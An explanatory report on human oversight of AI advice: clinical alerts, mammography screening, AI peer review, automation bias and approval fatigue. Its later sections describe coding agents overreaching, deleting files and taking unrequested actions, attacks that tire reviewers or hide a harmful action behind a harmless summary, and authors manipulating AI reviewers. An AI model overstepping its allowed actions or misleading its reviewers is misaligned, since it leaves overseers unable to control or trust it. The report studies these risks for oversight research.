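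The panel also traced 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, which is a danger if clinicians follow it. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases.

Ignored alerts cannot account for all 716 unjustified responses. Even if every refusal and every case of full compliance was unjustified, the remaining 289 must have come from clinicians who followed the advice in part. Clinicians often did something in response, but the panel thought it was not enough.

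An alert may also never reach the clinician. In the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

A clinician who follows good advice may still not change the patient's outcome. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions get better with little treatment. Others get worse whatever the clinic does, and some get worse because the patient cannot afford the medicine.

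Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients would have a treatment failure, and that a better decision at the clinic could prevent half of these. If the model flags eight of those ten cases, clinicians act on half of the flags, and the new treatment works three times in four, then three patients benefit and failures fall from 20 to 17. Flagging all ten cases would help less than one more patient on average, whereas acting on all eight correct flags would help three more.

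Penda's coaching in 2025 suggests that clinicians can learn to act on more alerts. The trial added no incentives or enforcement, so it measured the tool's effect when clinicians were free to ignore it. Requiring clinicians to follow its advice would put more good advice into practice, but also the 4% that was unsafe or inappropriate.

### AI as a reader of mammograms

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each breast-screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that routine or to one in which image-recognition software helped decide how many radiologists were needed. The software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists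 to examine.

The AI assisted radiologists on every mammogram, but on most of them it also replaced the second radiologist. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single radiologist. Dropping one of two readings for 90% of mammograms saves 45% of the work, close to the 44% reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

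Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The detection figures in the table come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

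| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial showed, as it was designed to do, that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but that difference could be chance, so the trial did not establish that AI lowered the rate. Lund University's headline of "fewer missed cancer cases" is therefore stronger than the evidence.

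Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found within two years. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have caused harm. The trial has not shown whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

Still, a flag is easier to act on here than at Penda. A radiologist who sees a mark is already looking for cancer, and a woman with a suspicious scan returns for further tests that can show whether she has it. At Penda, a clinical officer who sees a red alert has to reconsider a decision they have just made, often with the patient in the room.

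Software can also check radiologists without replacing any of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement tested in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus AI did better than the usual two radiologists alone. The same trial found that one radiologist plus AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists, which matters to programmes short of staff.

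England has begun a larger trial. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in November that it would involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, includes plans to compare the cost of two human readers with that of replacing the second reader with AI or using AI to sort the scans.

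## AI reviewing research papers and the people who referee them

Breast-screening programmes learn about many of the cancers they missed, because doctors diagnose them later. Conferences and journals seldom learn about their mistakes this way. A flawed paper can go unnoticed in the literature for years, and rejecting a good paper leaves no sign that the referees were wrong. Most trials of AI in peer review therefore measure how people respond to reviews, and few measure whether the reviews catch errors.

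Human refereeing is inconsistent. In 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. If they had picked papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. The workload has also grown. NeurIPS and two similar conferences, ICML and ICLR, received about 24,000 submissions in 2023, and Jayaram and colleagues estimate about 74,000 for 2026.

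AI can advise referees on their reviews, write its own reviews, or advise authors before they submit. Conferences have tried all three since late 2024.

### Advising the referees

ICLR tested an AI adviser on its 2025 submissions. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the tool, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built. It read each paper together with a referee's review and checked the review for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, but it did not judge the paper.

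Each review went through five calls to the model Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two calls drafted comments separately to get a wider range of suggestions, and a third merged the lists. A fourth checked the comments for accuracy and removed petty ones. The fifth matched each remaining comment to the part of the review it concerned.

The software then ran four automated tests, also using language models, to check that each set of comments offered constructive suggestions, addressed the referee, did more than restate the review, and followed the right format. If a set failed, the software ran the whole chain again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. About 96% of the feedback passed. None of the tests checked whether a comment was true, so accuracy depended on the fourth call in the chain.

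Feedback appeared about an hour after a referee submitted a review, and cost around 50 cents. Only the referee and the conference's chairs could see it, and the referee was free to ignore it.

The experiment randomly assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to a control group. In the first group, 18,946 reviews received feedback. The tool found nothing to improve in 2,692 others, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests. Referees revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. That comparison slightly favours the tool because it leaves out the 3,521 reviews that got no feedback. Counting those as unrevised gives 22.4%, still more than twice the control rate.

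Thakkar and colleagues had two AI researchers compare 100 reviews, revised after an AI tool suggested changes, with the originals. Without knowing which was which, the researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The referees of these 100 reviews had all adopted more than 60% of the tool's suggestions, so the 89% applies only to cases where the tool had worked. Across the whole experiment, referees adopted about one suggestion in six, according to a language model's count.

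The tool was supposed to sharpen the referees' own points without adding new ones, but some revisions show that it kept to this role only loosely. One referee complained that a paper on image classification ignored other visual tasks. The tool suggested asking how the method could be adapted to tasks such as object detection, and the referee copied its wording into the review, so the paper's authors had to answer questions that a model had written. Another referee asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the tool's feedback showed that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the referee asked about Llama 3 instead.

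The study did not measure whether decisions improved. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers that had at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the conference accepted the right papers. To test that, researchers would need a benchmark, such as a second committee's verdicts or papers with known errors. In the feedback group, authors wrote 6% longer replies to referees, but longer discussions may not lead to better judgements.

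There is also little reason to expect a large effect on decisions. The tool had no instructions to look for flaws the referee had missed. It also rarely corrected misunderstandings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

### Letting referees consult a model

Many referees use language models even when the conference doesn't provide one. ICML randomly assigned some of its 2026 referees to either a rule that banned language models or one that allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores, final decisions or referees' confidence. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5% to 7% longer.

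However, the experiment compared two rules, and many referees broke them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the respondents under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one forbidden use. If half of the referees under the permissive rule used a model, the two groups would differ in use by only about 27 percentage points, and a real effect of 0.4 points on a referee's score would show up as a difference of 0.11 points.

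NeurIPS's 2026 experiment looks more closely at how referees use AI help. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns a participating referee to write the review unaided, to consult a language model built into the reviewing website with little guidance, or to consult it with more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, then assess each review without knowing how the referee produced it. The software records every exchange with the model. Both the referee and the paper's authors must agree to take part.

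Those records should show what referees ask for, which could be learned only from a survey in the ICML experiment. But a referee in the unaided group can still open a chatbot in another window, and an area chair's opinion of a review is weak evidence that its criticisms are correct. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

### A review for every paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave every paper that entered full review for its 2026 conference one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 each, using credits that OpenAI donated. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human referees.

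The system first converted each paper into text that a model could read alongside the original pages. It then made five separate checks:

- **Story:** how the paper frames its problem
- **Presentation:** how clearly it is written
- **Evaluations:** whether the experiments support the claims
- **Correctness:** whether the mathematics and algorithms are right
- **Significance:** how the work relates to earlier research

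The model could run code when checking evaluations and correctness, and search the web when checking significance. Each check could draw on earlier results. The system then drafted a review, critiqued the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and produced a final version. Another automated check looked for problems such as a review that revealed the authors' names, and a person inspected the problems it flagged.

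To test whether this process helped, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a single request for a review.

| Type of planted error | Caught by a single request | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
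| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The dedicated check on significance had caught 53% of errors of that type, so the system left some errors it had found out of the final review. The test shows that the stages help, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a person, because it didn't count false alarms and no human referees reviewed the same altered papers.

Biswas and colleagues compared AI and human reviews by surveying authors and committee members, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and they rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were 0.67 points for identifying technical errors and 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain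 technical errors, by 0.22.

These ratings come from a self-selected group. Authors submitted 575 ratings of AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers, and people with strong opinions are usually the most willing to respond. The raters also knew which review came from AI. They might have resented a human review that had just led to their paper's rejection, whereas the AI review gave no score. Resentment is probably not the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

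Another problem is that authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate every review, human or AI, half a point lower than committee members do, and the headline figures pool all the responses, AI reviews would come out 0.18 points ahead for that reason alone. Committee members favoured the AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

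Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. If they are right, the AI and the human referees tend to miss different things, which would make the AI useful as an additional reviewer. Yet only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The extra concerns may have been too minor to matter, or the referees may already have made up their minds.

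King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the researchers could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the judges were an AI system and former journal editors, and that both preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of cases. The editors' preference is stronger evidence because a model may favour text that resembles its own.

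Earlier comparisons disagree. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews AI had written, rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. Counting points and asking editors for ratings measure different things, so both results may be right.

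Even if AI clearly outperformed human reviewers, that would not settle who should decide what to publish. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts King and Worthington's results as a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers. But he thinks choosing which ones to publish still requires an accountable editor and human referees the editor trusts.

### Advising authors before they submit

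Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gives its reviews to authors while they can still make changes. In November 2025, Google offered it to people submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and in January 2026 it offered it to ICML authors. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and no referee saw its comments.

Jayaram and colleagues explain why they did not ask a model to review each paper many times. Suppose each attempt raises ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of including the serious one. After ten attempts, the paper's author has about 100 possible problems to check for one serious error. If the attempts are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none of them includes it.

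PAT divides a paper into sections and uses more computing time on the difficult ones. A separate agent examines each section with access to the full paper. A final agent combines the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check that the papers and theorems they mention exist.

Google tested this process on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors in equations or proofs, all of which had led to a correction or retraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors with a single request, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%. In a functional analysis paper, Gemini accepted a false claim when given a single request, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

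The test included only 29 errors, so PAT's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The corrections and retractions were also public before the test, so the model may have encountered some of them in training or through PAT's web searches. Jayaram and colleagues argue that most of these errors would never have been published if a model had checked each paper beforehand. That assumes each paper's authors would have picked out the correct warning from any false ones, and the test did not count false alarms.

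The conference pilots used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and measured what authors thought of the results.

| Authors who said that PAT ... | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| was worth using again | 97% | 92.1% |
| gave mostly or entirely factual feedback | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| found theory gaps that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

One team learned of a simple bug they had missed for months, and had to rewrite and add seven or eight pages. In the ICML survey, 31% of respondents said the feedback led them to run new experiments. These reports are more persuasive than statements of general satisfaction, because an author who spends hours fixing an error presumably believes it was real.

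The published figures don't entirely agree. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, report 869 responses to the ICML survey, with 73.3% calling the feedback very or mostly helpful. The later paper gives 90.7%. According to the retrospective, the 35.4% refers only to papers that contained theory. The survey covers at most about a fifth of the roughly 4,500 ICML papers.

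PAT sometimes flagged a correct proof as wrong. Authors are well placed to catch these false alarms because they know the proof, and they have a strong incentive to fix real mistakes before a referee finds them. A referee who knows the argument less well may repeat the false criticism in a review. Jayaram and colleagues add that referees who hide their use of AI may defend its mistakes to protect their authority.

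Helping authors also changes the papers that referees receive. Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing the obvious faults can make a weak paper look strong. If a referee later runs the same tool, it will find few errors. Suppose PAT catches 16 of a paper's 20 errors and the authors fix those 16. A second run will probably miss most of the remaining four, as the first did, and the referee may take the short list of problems as a sign that the paper is sound.

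### Finding errors and judging worth

A paper can be free of errors and still not be worth publishing. The most common complaint in written comments on the AAAI pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. PAT avoids the problem by giving no ratings.

In *TASTE*, Anthropic researchers Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgement on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the preferred one scored at least two points higher and the researchers were strongly confident.

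Each model is given two proposals and must pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and each model's margin of error was about ten points, so almost none of the models was clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

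Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it, though a proposal that answers it closely can still be a poor use of a year.

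The human benchmark of 77% is less reliable than it appears. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions and when less confident scores were included. Some had misread a proposal, and others disagreed about whether a technique would work. The models answered without any discussion, and one commenter on the *TASTE* post at the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. A fairer comparison might let several models argue and revise their scores, as the researchers did.

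Models are better at designing studies than at choosing what to study. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at designing experiments. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A study design can have recognisable flaws, such as a missing control group. The value of a question depends more on what other researchers will do with the answer, which nobody can check at the time of review.

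A model's recommendation may also have little to do with its criticisms. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models summarise papers, criticise them, suggest improvements and decide whether to accept them. The suggestions usually matched the criticisms, but the two did not consistently support the decision. The main model, Qwen2.5-14B, is small and well behind current ones. Still, an editor should not assume that an AI's recommendation follows from its critique, even when the critique is sensible.

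### Scores and AI-written papers

Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Latona and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted reviews tended to give higher scores and could affect the outcome for papers near the acceptance threshold. This does not show that AI raised the scores, because referees who choose to use AI may be more generous anyway or may receive different papers. The randomised ICML experiment avoids that problem and found almost no effect on scores, although widespread rule-breaking would have made an effect hard to detect. Some inflation is still possible, but the two studies together make a large effect from limited AI help less likely.

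Neither study shows what would happen if AI gave the scores itself. An editor would want those scores to be consistent. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study in which models scored ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would do so ten times in a row for only about 57% of papers. Consistent scores can also be biased, since a model could overrate the same papers every time.

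Language models often favour their own writing, so an AI reviewer might well favour AI-written papers. The pilots at AAAI and ICLR cannot show whether this happens, because AAAI's AI reviews contained no scores and ICLR's tool commented on referees' reviews instead of rating papers. A direct test would give a reviewing model two versions of the same paper, one in the authors' words and one that AI had rewritten without changing the content, and compare the scores.

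Authors may also try to influence an AI reviewer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers with planted contradictions and found that the reviewers caught many of the contradictions but remained vulnerable to manipulation. A trick that fools one human referee may not fool the next, but if a conference uses the same model for every submission, a trick that works once could work in thousands of papers.

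## Why people miss errors in AI output

A person checking an AI system's work can miss errors in two different ways, known as automation bias and approval fatigue. In automation bias, the person accepts the machine's answer in place of their own. For example, a doctor who reads a model's diagnosis before reaching one may adopt it without noticing that a test result contradicts it. Approval fatigue can affect a programmer whose coding agent asks permission for every command. The programmer may approve the sixtieth request without reading it because the previous fifty-nine were harmless.

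Automation bias can affect a reviewer's first case of the day, while approval fatigue builds up over many requests. A remedy for one can make the other worse. Asking a doctor to write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's might protect the doctor's judgement, but asking a programmer to justify every approval would tire them sooner.

### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

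| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table has no results for the radiologists working alone, so part of each gap may come from good suggestions helping them rather than bad ones misleading them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include this baseline. Their diagnoses were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

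Training people to be sceptical of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

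Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who received AI recommendations without planted errors averaged 84.9%, and the others averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Across all cases, the first choice of diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the group without planted errors and 76.1% in the other group.

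Those averages understate the harm from bad recommendations because they include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the entire loss fell on those participants, they lost about 40 points per flawed case.

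The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it compares good advice with bad advice but doesn't compare either with the physicians' unaided judgement. Half of the recommendations given to the second group were wrong, far more than a physician would see from a good model. These physicians therefore had several chances to become suspicious, and more reason to look for errors than someone who sees one wrong recommendation in fifty.

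Evidence from working clinics is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. Wholesale copying would probably have made the notes easier to tell apart. But the test could have missed a few doctors accepting a few bad suggestions, which is how automation bias would appear if the chatbot was usually right.

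### Warnings and confidence colours

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the study, 72 physicians trained to use AI each assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. All of the physicians received three recommendations with planted errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a confidence score with a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score was averaged from ratings by three other language models from different families.

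Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit is probably real but could be small. The trial tested both parts of the remedy together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure added anything beyond the colours.

The coloured light adds a check by three AI models and leaves the decision to the physician. It can help only if those models detect the error. The researchers planted these errors, so the three models had no special reason to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake that other models also tend to make, the light may be green, and a physician who trusts it could be worse off than one with no light.

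### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask permission to run a command or change a file. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). At that rate, someone who approved every request without reading it would rarely regret it. The figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

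The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or deadlines more than trust in the agent.

Anthropic had a research vendor test how often people block dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a study environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while an automated check blocked 937, or 89%.

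Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers were missing about five in six dangerous commands before they could have tired. If everyone had kept up the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Perhaps they were used to approving prompts in their ordinary work, or could not tell what a command would do from reading it.

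Anthropic also reports that the check alone blocked 800 commands and the person alone blocked 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a block from either the check or a tester had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% for the check alone to 89.6%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's, so the commands the check missed were apparently harder for people as well.

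The study has serious limits. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a deleted file. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rates from the experiment, even though a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

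Records of real use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. People chose which mode to use, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In addition, a model graded the sessions.

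Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

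Attackers can exploit tired reviewers too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests. An attacker might instead exploit automation bias by having an agent present a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

### What makes a request reviewable

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They are evidently reading the plans, but a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught an error, since they may prefer another approach or have thought of something to add.

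A programmer can compare a plan with what they asked for. A permission prompt for a single command is harder to judge, because the command may be one of thirty steps and whether it is right depends on the others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the approval prompts in existing products. Plans and previews of file changes gave reviewers the most information, but the most common prompts showed one raw command on a single line.

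Some prompts contain too little information for even a careful expert to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Such uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. A better prompt might show which files the command would delete and whether the user could recover them.

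Reviewing an agent's plan won't catch later departures from it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the folders they were allowed to use but did more than anyone had asked. Someone therefore has to compare the finished work with the plan, or software has to block actions outside the plan.

Asking less often should also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as limited and argues that a guard that interrupts someone five times can protect them better than one that interrupts hundreds of times. Its results come from a model of fatigue, not from experiments on people. For a rough calculation based on Anthropic's figures, suppose a fresh reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests and a tired one catches 5%. A filter that keeps the reviewer fresh needs to pass on only 29% of the dangerous requests to match a system that asks about everything,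 even if the rest run unchecked. Better filters would do much better, but the reviewer would still contribute little unless the requests became easier to judge.

Fewer approval prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some relied on a model to review them, and some set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

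People who set rules saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people who approved each action, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, users had approved 133 when asked. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why people with rules blocked less. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected and look less closely at the prompts it produced.

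Yan's participants still did far better than Anthropic's testers. The published counts imply that people with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach and people who approved each action blocked about 60%. The prompts described purchases and messages in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each feature mattered.

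Anthropic's usage data, which the Singapore Consensus cites, suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when it goes wrong. That can work for mistakes they can undo, but an interruption comes too late once the agent has sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.

### Help for the reviewer

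AI can also help people review AI output by pointing out possible errors. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of short texts and showed reviewers eight critiques of each summary. Reviewers with critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than reviewers without them. When people had deliberately written a subtle flaw into a summary, the critiques raised the share of reviewers who spotted it from 27% to 45%.

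*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and CriticGPT learned to find such bugs from their ratings of critiques. Human reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did.

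Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself but reported fewer imaginary ones. OpenAI reported that reviewers with CriticGPT did better than those without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers rated "flawless". Part of the difference arises because the critic selects suspicious answers. Some may come from automation bias, since a confident critique can persuade a reviewer that a sound answer is flawed.

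What the assistant shows people therefore matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested nine forms of help for people checking facts in Gemini's answers. It focused on 280 sentences for which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of these, so people needed to use its research without trusting its verdict.

Showing people only search results and quotations from web pages worked best. When the AI's verdict, which they couldn't see, was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3% unaided to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, a difference that could be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided reviewers when it was wrong. Once people saw the verdict, they could adopt it instead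 of judging the quotations themselves.

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and had several people with quotations decide the rest by majority vote. Together, they judged 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The people decided 15% of the sentences and got 84.5% of those right.

As the fact-checkers gained practice, their unaided accuracy across the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations then no longer helped them, and the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. This seems to conflict with Qazi and colleagues' second trial, in which the confidence colours helped physicians. The results may differ because Jain and colleagues took the confidence score from the same model that gave the verdict, whereas the colours came from three other models, so physicians could use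 them to spot ChatGPT's mistakes.

Quotations also helped in legal work. A court may issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, so nobody is there to point out faults in the claim. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case of this kind, although the files average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 granted judgments and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them.

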